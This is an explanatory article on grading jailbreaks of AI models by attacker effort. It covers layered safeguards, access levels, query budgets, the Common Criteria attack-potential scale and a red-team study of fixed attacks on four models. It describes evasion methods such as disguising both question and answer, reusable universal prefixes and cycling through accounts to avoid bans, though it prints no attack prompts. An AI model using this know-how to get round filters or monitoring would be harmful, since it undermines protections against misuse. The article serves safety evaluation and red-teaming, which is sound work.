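# Light and expert jailbreaks: classifying attacks on AI safeguards by the effort they need

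## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the attacker's effort

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. A safeguard is any measure that blocks misuse of a deployed model, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts or checking who may open an account. Jailbreaks range from a single prompt that anyone can copy to attacks that take skilled people many hours, thousands of queries and some knowledge of the system.

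A light attack, at the low end of that scale, needs little skill, few queries and no special knowledge of the target. An expert attack, at the high end, needs skilled people or heavy computation, many queries and often knowledge of the safeguards. Neither term is standard. Institutes, laboratories and papers use several other pairs of terms for roughly the same contrast, and these pairs differ slightly in meaning.

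*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on jailbreaks, defines a jailbreak formally. An attacker starts with a harmful prompt P that a safety-trained model M would normally refuse, and applies a transformation T to get a new prompt, T(P). The model returns a response R = M(T(P)). A judging function then compares R with P, and the jailbreak has worked if R fulfils the intent of P. The judging function doesn't use T(P) because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. Nearly all of an attacker's effort goes into finding T. How much effort that takes depends on everything between the attacker and the answer, which in a commercial product includes much more than M.

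### The path of a harmful request

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the layers of safeguards that a hypothetical developer uses against harmful requests, such as a user asking a commercial chatbot for help making a chemical weapon. The large developers describe much the same layers in their own products.

The user first needs an account. An identity check, which banks call "know your customer", does little to stop someone with a clean record, but it can help the developer keep a banned user from returning under another name.

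The request then goes through an input filter, normally a classifier, which is a separate model that judges whether text is harmful. Fortune (2025) likens classifiers to extra security gates in front of the main model. The filter rejects a plainly worded harmful request and logs the incident. It also rejects some harmless requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a deliberate "safety margin" in the company's cybersecurity classifiers. They also block some requests that are probably innocent, so that an attacker who narrowly evades them gets only harmless help.

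A disguised request that passes the filter must still get past the model's refusal training. The developer has trained the model to decline requests of this kind, and it may do so even when the wording is strange. An attack can also fail less visibly, when the model complies but gives a wrong or muddled answer. Careful evaluators therefore check both whether the model answered and whether the answer is correct.

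The output filter comes next and checks the request and the answer together. A heavily disguised question can still produce an answer in plain language, which the filter can catch, so the attacker may have to disguise the answer too. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks, most of them made by experienced testers attacking deployed systems. Of the 28, 19 disguised both the question and the answer.

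An attack that passes every filter can still fail if the developer later acts against the attacker's account. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe suspends a user who keeps sending suspicious requests, then warns and bans them, and reports the worst cases to the authorities after a human review. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) similarly lists offline detection and disruption of threats as a layer behind refusals and classifiers, with a stricter boundary for accounts that the company rates as higher risk. Such monitoring most hinders attacks that need many tries, because each blocked try adds to the account's record.

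Even a jailbreak that works may not work for long. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer pays rewards for reported jailbreaks and uses them to update the model and classifiers every 24 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models, distinguishes three kinds of safeguards in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep dangerous users out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time.

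Earlier evaluations often attacked the model without the filters around it, according to *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026), so their high success rates may not carry over to a finished product.

### What testers count

Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers may be employees, contractors, government staff or outsiders working for a reward. They usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of either harmful requests or attempts on which an attack works. These two rates can differ widely. If an attack works on 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it will get an answer to about 83% of requests within five tries (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83).

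*Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, published in May 2024 by the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), reported on five publicly used language models, identified only by colours, and gave jailbreak results for four of them. The testers put harmful questions to each model, some from a public benchmark and some from a private set, and asked each question once unaltered and once with an attack. The attacks were basic. Each used a ready-made template or a short procedure that took a handful of calls to a second model, and none needed more than ordinary access to the service. The testers tuned one attack per model on a small set of questions and measured it on others.

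Without an attack, most of the models rarely complied, though one answered up to 28% of the private harmful questions. With an attack, every model complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* put the five-attempt figure at 90% to 100%. The institute also ran the attacks on harmless questions about similar subjects and saw no substantial loss of accuracy, which suggests that the harmful answers were often correct too. It could not check those answers directly because it had no answer key for the harmful questions that it could report against.

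Basic attacks worked on leading chatbots in 2024. Since then, results have diverged widely between developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold.

Xu and colleagues point out that an attack with a high success rate may not reproduce from one run to the next, and that two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses, which call for different defences. The rate also does not show how much effort it took to find an attack. It treats every answered question alike, although someone planning serious harm usually needs answers to a long series of questions.

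For that reason, testers give special weight to the universal jailbreak, one method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK institute contrasts a model that once said something toxic with a recipe that a person can reuse to get harmful and accurate information. Definitions of "universal" vary. In the FAR.AI study, Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of their test domains. Clymer and colleagues require an automatic or trivially easy procedure that turns any question into an input whose answer matches what unrestricted access would give. A jailbreak that succeeds on 80% of requests would meet the first definition but not the second. A claim that testers found no universal jailbreak therefore means little unless the reader knows which threshold they used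 and how hard they tried.

### What the attacker can see

The effort an attack takes also depends on how much of the target system the attacker can see. An attacker with black-box access, like an ordinary customer, sees only the model's answers, including its refusals, and can use them to revise the next prompt. Xu and colleagues' survey found that most published attacks work with black-box access, which makes them a practical concern as well as an academic one.

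White-box access means seeing the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal workings. An attacker with this access can compute, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely. Anyone can get this access to an open-weight model by downloading it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that people can also cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off the filters around it, and that the developer cannot patch downloaded copies. Safeguards can be open-weight too. When OpenAI released the weights of some safety classifiers in 2025, the AI safety professor David Krueger told Fortune that the release would help attackers as well as defenders.

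Grey-box access lies between the two. The attacker has some inside information or faces relaxed controls. Red-teamers are often given this access deliberately. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends telling the red team exactly how the safeguards work, or loosening the thresholds at which they trigger, because a real attacker might put in far more effort than any test can, and inside help makes up for some of the missing time. A grey-box result therefore doesn't directly estimate what an attacker without that help could do in the same number of hours.

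### By whom, and at what cost

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what resources they have and what they want. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the attacker is a "novice", a person with little or no experience in the dangerous field and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A team of state-funded specialists would need a different threat model, because safeguards that suffice against the novice might not slow the team down much. The UK institute advises developers to say which attackers they have in mind when they state what their safeguards should achieve.

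Without a threat model, people naturally ask whether anyone can jailbreak a new AI system. The answer is nearly always yes, so it cannot help them choose between products or decide whether a safeguard is good enough. The UK institute's trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for its model Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also says that every safeguard in use across the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones in time. The company says it aims to keep jailbreaks either narrow or "very expensive to produce".

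The dispute over Fable 5 that prompted the statement is an example. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. The Decoder reported that the ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The order stemmed from a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, obtained code showing how to exploit one. This was a jailbreak, at least a minor one, but when Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models already on the market, they identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained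 a new classifier against the technique. This account comes from Anthropic, an interested party, and by its description the government's letter gave no specific reasons. If the comparison with other models is right, though, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new.

Asking who can jailbreak a system, and with how much effort, is more useful because the answers differ between systems and can bear on a decision. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents its tests as a way to find what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak each model reliably. Clymer and colleagues compare the hours a user would spend evading the safeguards with the hours the model's help would save. If evasion takes more time than the help saves, a novice has little reason to bother. These estimates, however, depend on guesses about attackers whom nobody has observed. Google DeepMind's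 paper says that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to get from that measure to overall risk.

### Other words for the same contrast

Researchers have no common vocabulary for attacks that take little effort and attacks that take a lot. Many call an attack "static" or "fixed" if it is prepared in advance and does not change in response to the target model's answers, and "dynamic" or "adaptive" if the attacker repeatedly revises it using those answers or the model's internal signals. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, divides the field more finely, from single-pass attacks to attacks that use the target's feedback in a loop.

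| Source | Toward the light end | Toward the expert end | What the words sort by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | "basic and widely accessible" | many hours of work by specialised experts | skill and time |
| Timm and colleagues | static | dynamic | whether the attack changes with the target's responses |
| Timm and colleagues | random search | expert-guided | who chooses the combination of techniques |
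| *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* | simple, single-mechanism | complex compositions | number of techniques in one attack |
| *Jailbreak Foundry* | single-pass, sampling | stateful, victim-loop | use of earlier attempts and feedback |
| Anthropic | works on the first or second try | skilled prompting and many retries | effort to turn the jailbreak into an attack |

"Expert" is also ambiguous. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks separates expertise in the dangerous field, such as hacking, from expertise in handling language models, and a person can have plenty of one and none of the other. "Static" can mislead too, because a static attack can still involve expertise. In the expert-guided attacks of Timm and colleagues, experienced people chose the combinations, but nobody altered an attack after seeing how the target responded.

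## What makes an attack light or expert

An attack can take a lot of one kind of effort and almost none of another. A hobbyist might work on a jailbreak for weeks without spending any money, while a well-funded team might rent enough computing power to search for one overnight. Any grade from light to expert therefore combines different kinds of effort, and two people who give the same grade may not be counting the same kinds.

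### The kinds of effort

Skill in jailbreaking is the ability to get a language model past its safeguards. It includes knowing which disguises tend to work, inferring what triggered a refusal, and combining techniques that fail on their own. An attacker needs a lot of this skill to compose a new attack on a system with several filters, but none to paste in a prompt from a web forum.

Knowledge of the harmful subject is separate from skill at jailbreaking. A microbiologist who has never tried to trick a chatbot may know exactly what to ask but not how to get the model to answer, while a practised jailbreaker may get answers to almost anything without knowing which questions matter or noticing that a step in an answer is wrong. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* describes a growing body of research that treats getting past the safeguards and getting something useful out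 of the model as separate goals.

Harmful requests differ in how much subject knowledge they need. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) uses a language model to sort them into simple and complex ones. A request is simple if a non-expert could plausibly think of it, even if they couldn't carry it out. It is complex if the idea depends on specialised knowledge that a layperson would not know exists. Formal or academic wording does not make a request complex, and doubtful cases count as simple. For example, asking how to make a notorious poison is simple, while asking about a little-known fault in one stage of its production is complex. A benchmark of well-formed complex questions gives the attacker this knowledge in advance, so its success rates mostly reflect skill in jailbreaking.

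Knowledge of the safeguards includes which filters are in place, what they look for and how sensitive they are. An ordinary customer may know only that the system refused a request, while a red-teamer working with the developer may know which classifier blocked it and how close it came to passing. According to *DecipherGuard* (2025), attackers don't need full knowledge, but some helps. Technical documentation, or even the name of the model behind a product, can help them study the model's common failures and plan attacks that exploit them.

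Attackers' access to a model ranges from black-box, for an ordinary chatbot customer, to white-box, for someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates an outside evaluator's access to the model from the evaluator's information and time. It defines grey-box access more narrowly than usual, as a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Facts about the safeguards count as information instead. This separation is also useful for grading attackers, because someone could have a leaked description of a filter and still see only the model's answers.

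The query budget is the number of requests an attacker can send before giving up, running out of money or being banned. *JailbreakSkill* (2026), which presents an automated red-teaming tool, allowed at most ten calls to the target model for each harmful request. The tool averaged 4.14 calls on one public set of requests and 4.63 on another. Other automated searches need thousands of calls. An attacker who needs only a few calls might finish before anyone reviews the account, but one who needs thousands would probably have to use many accounts or find a provider that does little monitoring.

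Time can mean hours of human work or hours on the clock, and the two differ when an attack is automated. The attack in *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes about 3 minutes and 10 seconds per request and can run unattended. Nearly all of that time is taken up by three calls to a helper model, at about 50 seconds each, and three calls to commercial models, at about 10 seconds each. A manual campaign by specialists can take weeks. Testers also have limited time. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo each had less than a week to examine the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A test that short provides only weak evidence about what an attacker could do with months.

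Money pays for queries, accounts, hardware and other people's skill, and computation is the processing that an attack needs. Someone who rewords a prompt on a free account needs neither. The three-minute attack ran its helper model on a data-centre graphics processor, which a person would have to buy or rent. Timm and colleagues estimate how much an attacker should expect to spend on queries before finding a universal jailbreak. Their attacker tests a pool of candidates one at a time and drops the weak ones after a few cheap trials. Where no candidate proved universal, they give only a lower bound. They are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. They calculate the price of a query from the text processed and the developer's rates, so the figure leaves out wages for the people who write the candidates.

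### Attack potential

Laboratories that certify the security of IT products also have to combine different kinds of effort into one grade. They use a rating called attack potential, for which an evaluator scores an attack on five factors and adds up the points. The rating comes from the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022, also issued as ISO/IEC 18045), the testing manual of the international certification scheme Common Criteria.

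The table below lists the points and uses them to score two imagined jailbreaks. In the first, a person with no training spends an evening rewording a refused request on an ordinary account until the model complies. In the second, a specialist in attacking language models and a chemist work together for three weeks. The developer has described its filters to them under a non-disclosure agreement, and they have written their own search software.

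| Factor | Points | Evening of rewording | Three-week team attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, then rising with each further month to 19 for anything over six months | 0 | 4 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 | 4 |
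| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 1 | 23 |

An attack that totals 0 to 9 points requires only Basic attack potential. Higher totals require Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) or Beyond High (25 or more). The evening of rewording is Basic, and the team attack is High. A product passes at a given level only if it withstands every attack at or below that level. A product that claims to resist High attackers therefore fails if a single 21-point attack succeeds.

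The points rest on fairly exact definitions. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, and an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only when different steps need expert skill in strictly different fields, such as jailbreaking and chemistry. Restricted information is what a developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical information is known to only a few people. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many copies, or samples, the attack requires.

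The manual counts motivation as part of attack potential but gives it no points of its own, because it is hard to judge from a motive how likely an attack is. It also states that the point values are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for a particular technology.

The scale would need a good deal of adjusting for language models. It is coarsest at the low end, where many jailbreaks fall. If a proficient prompt-writer works on a chatbot for two weeks, using only public information and standard equipment, the attack scores 2 for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for the window of opportunity. The total of 9 is still Basic, the same level as a prompt pasted from a forum. The manual is also unclear about this end of the scale. In its worked example, a layman needs about 42 hours on average to guess a short numeric password. This attack scores 1, which the manual calls below Basic, although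 its table starts Basic at zero.

The window of opportunity factor also fits chatbots poorly. It suits a product that an attacker may have to steal, or may destroy while testing. Anyone can reach a public chatbot, and the limit is how many suspicious requests an account can send before the developer closes it. It is unclear from the manual whether an account counts as a sample, but an evaluator could treat each banned account as a used-up one. If the imagined team went through a hundred accounts, its window score would then rise from 4 points to 10 and its total from 23 to 29, which is Beyond High.

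Adding a second expert field raises the score only from 6 to 8, yet that second field may be the hardest thing for someone who wants to misuse a model to acquire. For example, a novice and a chemist can copy the same jailbreak, but only the chemist can judge the chemistry.

The rating also accounts poorly for chance. The basic model leaves out attacks that rely on unlikely chance occurrences, though an evaluator may use them to justify a different rating. A jailbreak that works on only a small share of attempts can still be practical, because the attacker can try again. Certification also applies to a particular version of a product, while a developer may change a chatbot's filters from one day to the next.

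Engineers who test ordinary software have met some of these difficulties. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, reviews a version of the rating that evaluators developed for smartcards. He says people apply this version to products it was never meant for because few other accepted methods exist. Connected devices, for instance, get regular patches, while smartcards are hard to update. His group's slides sketch three simpler levels for software. A low-level attacker has little expertise on the target, limited time and publicly available tools. A medium-level attacker also has limited time, but has significant expertise and home-made or adapted tools. An advanced attacker has high expertise and significant time. These levels are close to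 the scale from light to expert attacks, although the slides do not mention jailbreaks.

Nobody seems to have published work that applies attack potential itself to language models, but researchers have tried related ideas on AI. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) proposes judging an attack on an AI system by its goal, the knowledge it needs and its cost, which depends partly on how much of the work the attacker can automate. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) proposes a severity score for attacks on machine learning, modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which companies use to rank software flaws. Security experts rank the attributes that go into the new score.

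*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) later tested such scores on language models. One table rates eight white-box jailbreaks on 15 factors. The scores for skill level range only from 5 to 7, and most of the other factors vary about as little. Scores this similar can't separate light attacks from expert ones. However, white-box jailbreaks are a fairly uniform group, so a wider mix of attacks might get more varied scores.

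### Finding cost and using cost

Suppose the three-week team posts its jailbreak online, and a stranger with no training copies it. If only the stranger's effort counts, the score drops from 23 points to 1, with 0 each for time, expertise, knowledge and equipment and 1 for the window of opportunity.

Discovering a jailbreak can take a different amount of effort from applying one already discovered. The team's jailbreak is an expert attack when classified by the effort to discover it, but a light attack when classified by the effort to apply it. Calling a jailbreak "hard" or "easy" without specifying which kind of effort is meant can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate the other.

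The general Common Criteria manual does not separate finding an attack from carrying it out. Its elapsed time runs from first suspecting a weakness to carrying out the attack. The smartcard version separates the two phases, which it calls identification and exploitation, and adds up points for each. O'Donoghue's comparison shows that a long identification phase gets at most 6 points for time, while a long exploitation phase gets as many as 10. The heavier weight makes sense because a slow exploitation phase slows every later attack as well as the first.

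Common Criteria also assumes that identifying a weakness produces a script, a step-by-step description that someone can use against another copy of the product. With a jailbreak, the script may be just a block of text, and it may work in every conversation with the same model. For example, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* mentions an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which searches for a universal prefix, a piece of text that gets many different requests past a deployed system's safeguards. Most of the effort goes into finding the prefix, which can then be reused for later requests.

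Other attacks spread the effort more evenly across requests. The three-minute attack starts over with each request, so a hundred questions would take a little over five hours of machine time. If F is the effort of finding a jailbreak, U the effort of using it for one request and n the number of requests, the discoverer's total effort is F + nU, while someone who copies the jailbreak needs only nU. A high F therefore protects against copiers only while the discoverer keeps the jailbreak private or the developer blocks it.

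Published figures often measure only the effort of finding an attack or only the effort of using one, without being labeled as such. *JailbreakRadar* (2024), which compares many attacks, measures the effort of using them. It counts the time for most human-written prompts and simple disguises as zero, because people have already collected them and adapting one takes almost no time. The dollar estimates of Timm and colleagues measure the cost of finding an attack, and they depend on how the attacker searches. For comparison, they also priced a "blind" attacker who runs the full test on every candidate instead of screening out the weak ones early.

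The distinction also matters when deciding what to publish. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems. They keep their attack prompts and templates private, partly because releasing them could make misuse easier. They recommend asking whether a disclosure only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

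### Skill and adaptivity

People often assume that fixed attacks are crude and adaptive ones sophisticated, but skill and adaptivity vary independently.

| | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Little skill | A person copies a prompt and sends it unchanged | A novice keeps rephrasing, or runs a public tool |
| Much skill | An expert composes an attack in advance and never alters it | An expert team studies each response and revises the attack |

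Sending a copied prompt takes little skill, however much effort its author put into writing it. The target may receive exactly the same input from an expert's fixed attack, but the expert had to choose and combine techniques carefully to make it. If the attack fails, the expert can't use the target's response to improve it without breaking the rule that the attack stays fixed.

A novice who adapts by rewording a request after every refusal needs a larger query budget than someone who pastes in a single prompt, but not necessarily more skill. A tool can also supply the skill. *JailbreakSkill* starts with a library of 16 techniques. Its planner chooses the order in which to try them and stops at the first success, so the user only has to supply the harmful request. Common Criteria makes a similar exception for ordinary computer attacks. Better equipment normally requires more expertise, but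 not when others have built and freely distributed tools that take little expertise to use.

When an expert team gets feedback on its attacks, its skill and adaptation reinforce each other. The team can infer more from a refusal than a novice can, and it knows which part of the attack to change. A test that compares such a team with someone who pastes in a prompt varies both skill and adaptation, so it can't show which made the difference.

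The number of turns in a conversation is a poor measure of whether an attack is light or expert. Gradually steering a model takes patience and judgement, but not every long exchange involves steering. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) takes its follow-up questions from a list that the researchers wrote beforehand. Many are generic, such as requests for more detail or for a better version of the last answer. An attacker who works through such a list without regard to the replies is running a fixed attack, however many turns it takes.

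A single-message attack can also take a lot of work to prepare. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (Hossain, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that consist of one prompt, but it lets the attacker prepare that prompt offline with open-source models and harmfulness classifiers. The study combined 912 disguising strategies with 125 harmful requests to get 114,000 candidate prompts. The developer of the target model would see only the prompt the attacker finally sent, so account monitoring would reveal little. The drawback of preparing offline is that a prompt that works on a local stand-in may fail on the real target.

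### Sorting by technique, harm or access

Most published classifications of jailbreaks do not sort them by effort. Maple and colleagues sort single-prompt attacks by mechanism, the way an attack gets round the safeguards. Their scheme has four families, divided into eight categories and 17 mechanisms, and they assign each attack only to its dominant mechanism. This lets a benchmark's makers state which kinds of attack they have covered. Version 1.0 of the benchmark includes at least one attack from each of the eight categories but does not cover all 17 mechanisms.

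Sorting by mechanism also helps a developer decide what to repair. Role-play attacks, template attacks, and attacks that wrap a request in a special format or structure had among the highest average success rates across the eight open-weight models in the MLCommons test. A developer could respond by training the model on more examples of these attacks. Knowing that an attack took an expert 40 hours would help the developer judge whether a novice could have made it, but not decide what to repair.

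An attack's mechanism is partly related to the effort it needs. *JailbreakRadar* found that human-written prompts and simple disguises take almost no time to apply, while attacks that search for a prompt by computation usually take longer. But the mechanism isn't enough to grade an attack's effort, since a role-play prompt may be copied from a forum or revised for weeks. In the MLCommons benchmark, every attack is a single prompt from someone with black-box access, and its category does not show how long the original author took to find it.

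Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types by technique, but they come closer to grading effort by also recording what each attack requires. Their added columns show what access the attack needs, whether it needs repeated feedback from the target, and whether the attacker must train a model, use an existing one as a helper, or have only the target. Attacks of the same type often differ in these columns. For example, some attacks that rely mainly on manipulative strategies designed by people need repeated feedback, while others need no prior interaction with the target. The columns don't measure hours of human work or knowledge of the harmful subject.

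Hossain and colleagues sort by intended harm instead, placing each request in one of 14 categories of cyberattack, such as phishing or malware. They criticise earlier schemes for grouping prompts by style without connecting them to what the attacker wants. Sorting by harm can show which kinds of request a model guards against least well. It doesn't show how much effort an attack needs, since the same jailbreak can often be used for requests from any category. Maple and colleagues treat harm and mechanism as independent for much the same reason, and test each type of harm with several mechanisms.

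Sorting by access is most useful for reading test reports. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They designed the levels for evaluators rather than attackers, so that companies, testers and policymakers can agree on what "appropriate" access means under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Readers can use the level to see how much help a red team had, but not how skilled it was, because a skilled team and a novice can both work at the lowest level.

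## What fixed attacks achieve

Testers can prepare a large batch of fixed attacks, send it unchanged to several models and compare the results. FAR.AI did this in June and July 2026 for its AI Security Leaderboard, a public ranking of how well leading models withstand jailbreaks. A program assembled two-thirds of the attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer composed the rest, so the results also show how much skill helps when the attacker cannot adapt.

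### Building the attacks

Timm and colleagues used only static attacks in the study. They count an attack as static even if it uses a language model to rewrite the harmful request, as long as that model never sees how the target responds. They left out dynamic attacks because each one needs its own search against the live model, which is practical for a few requests but not for 1,500 attacks on hundreds of requests. They expect dynamic attacks to do better against the most robust models, where static ones "tend to plateau".

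The attacks combine 67 building blocks, which the researchers call primitives. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can work on their own. Another 21 strengthen an attack without carrying the request, 17 change the form of the text or convert it to another medium, and six are follow-up messages to send after the model's first answer. Most come from published papers, public code and online communities, and FAR.AI developed a few. The researchers rewrote the borrowed ones because developers tend to patch the exact wording of widely circulated attacks, which may leave the underlying mechanism working.

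The blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations. A program drew 1,000 of these at random, spread evenly across the 23 core strategies. One experienced red-teamer composed another 500 with the same even spread, choosing supporting blocks based on what tends to work but not tailoring the set to any model or subject. The even spread also prevented the red-teamer from putting all 500 attempts into the most promising strategy, so the expert set probably understates what the same person could have done without these limits.

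### Requests, screening and grading

The team used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half are technical questions about information that has little legitimate use, whatever reason the asker gives. Two outside specialists rated each of these questions. The other half are less technical but make the harmful aim plain. An attack that worked on every request in one half and none in the other would score 50%, below the 75% required to count as a universal jailbreak.

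Running every attack on every request against four models would have taken more than two million conversations (1,500 × 360 × 4). The researchers therefore screened the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain. They first tried each attack on eight requests and kept it if it worked on at least four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, they ran the attacks that were left on all 72 requests in the domain, and counted any that worked on at least 54 as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. This screening loses few good candidates. If successes are independent, an attack that works on exactly 75% of requests has only about a 3% chance of failing the first test.

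A smaller language model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the answers. It scored how fully each answer complied, how well it addressed the request, and how much of the harmful information on a checklist for that request it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three scores. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand to check the grader. The grader had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the published counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

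The misses also make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If they were spread evenly across attacks, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% (0.764 × 0.98 + 0.023 × 0.02 ≈ 0.75). The real effect is probably smaller, because the best attacks tend to get full answers, which are presumably easier to grade.

That miss rate comes entirely from two models that the team could break, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The 200 labelled answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real jailbreaks, so the check could not measure how often the grader misses one on a well-defended model. Still, a universal jailbreak succeeds repeatedly, so it would go undetected only if the grader missed most of those successes.

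Nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The labellers were experts in jailbreaking, not chemistry or biology, and judged only whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess. Earlier research had found a "jailbreak tax", a loss of accuracy when a model answers under a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that this loss disappears as models become more capable, but did not measure it.

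### Two models broke and two held

The table shows how many attacks were universal in at least one domain. The last column gives a baseline, for which the team sent each request ten times without a jailbreak and counted it as answered if any reply passed the grader.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Plain requests answered, of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
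| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four models refused nearly every plain request, so a test without jailbreaks would have shown little difference between them. With fixed attacks, the difference is very large, and an attacker can try another model if one refuses.

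Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that resisted the attacks, had no advantage in their settings. The team ran the opening test on them at medium reasoning and on the other two models at their highest level, and more reasoning before an answer generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. The team also found no universal jailbreaks for the preceding models from the same two developers, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. However, newer versions are not always more resistant. A larger number of random attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 than against Grok 4.3.

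Biology was the exception for the models that broke. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the expert set contained none that worked on Grok 4.5. Filters may explain much of this. Google's service blocked almost every plain biological request before the model generated any text, but at most 3% of plain requests in any other domain. SpaceXAI's service blocked more than 80% of plain biological requests. The grader may have contributed too, since it missed a third of the real successes in biology. If those misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack that worked every time would have scored only 67%. Attacks could still pass the threshold, since ten of the expert's attacks had done so in biology on Grok 4.3.

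### What the expert added

Per attack, the expert succeeded about 12 times as often as random search on Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains, while most of those found by random search worked in only one.

To find the source of this advantage, Timm and colleagues compared average success rates across ten pairings of the two breakable models with the five domains. They ranked the pairings by how often random attacks succeeded, then by how often expert attacks did. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 would mean no relation. The expert did best where random attacks already did fairly well, which suggests that expertise made attacks on the same weak points more effective and did not uncover different ones.

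The choice of building blocks supports the same conclusion. The researchers measured how much each block raised or lowered the success rate of the random attacks that contained it. Every block that the expert used far more often than chance raised the success rate. Random search also included many blocks that did nothing or made an attack slightly worse, which the expert had left out.

The study's design favours a high correlation, though. The expert had to use the same 67 blocks as the program and got no feedback from the models, so they had little opportunity to find a new kind of weakness. Ten pairings from two models are also a small sample, and one person composed the whole expert set. Another red-teamer might have chosen better or worse blocks. The result supports the fairly narrow conclusion that knowing which public techniques to combine helps an attacker a great deal, even one who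 never adapts.

### The price of a find

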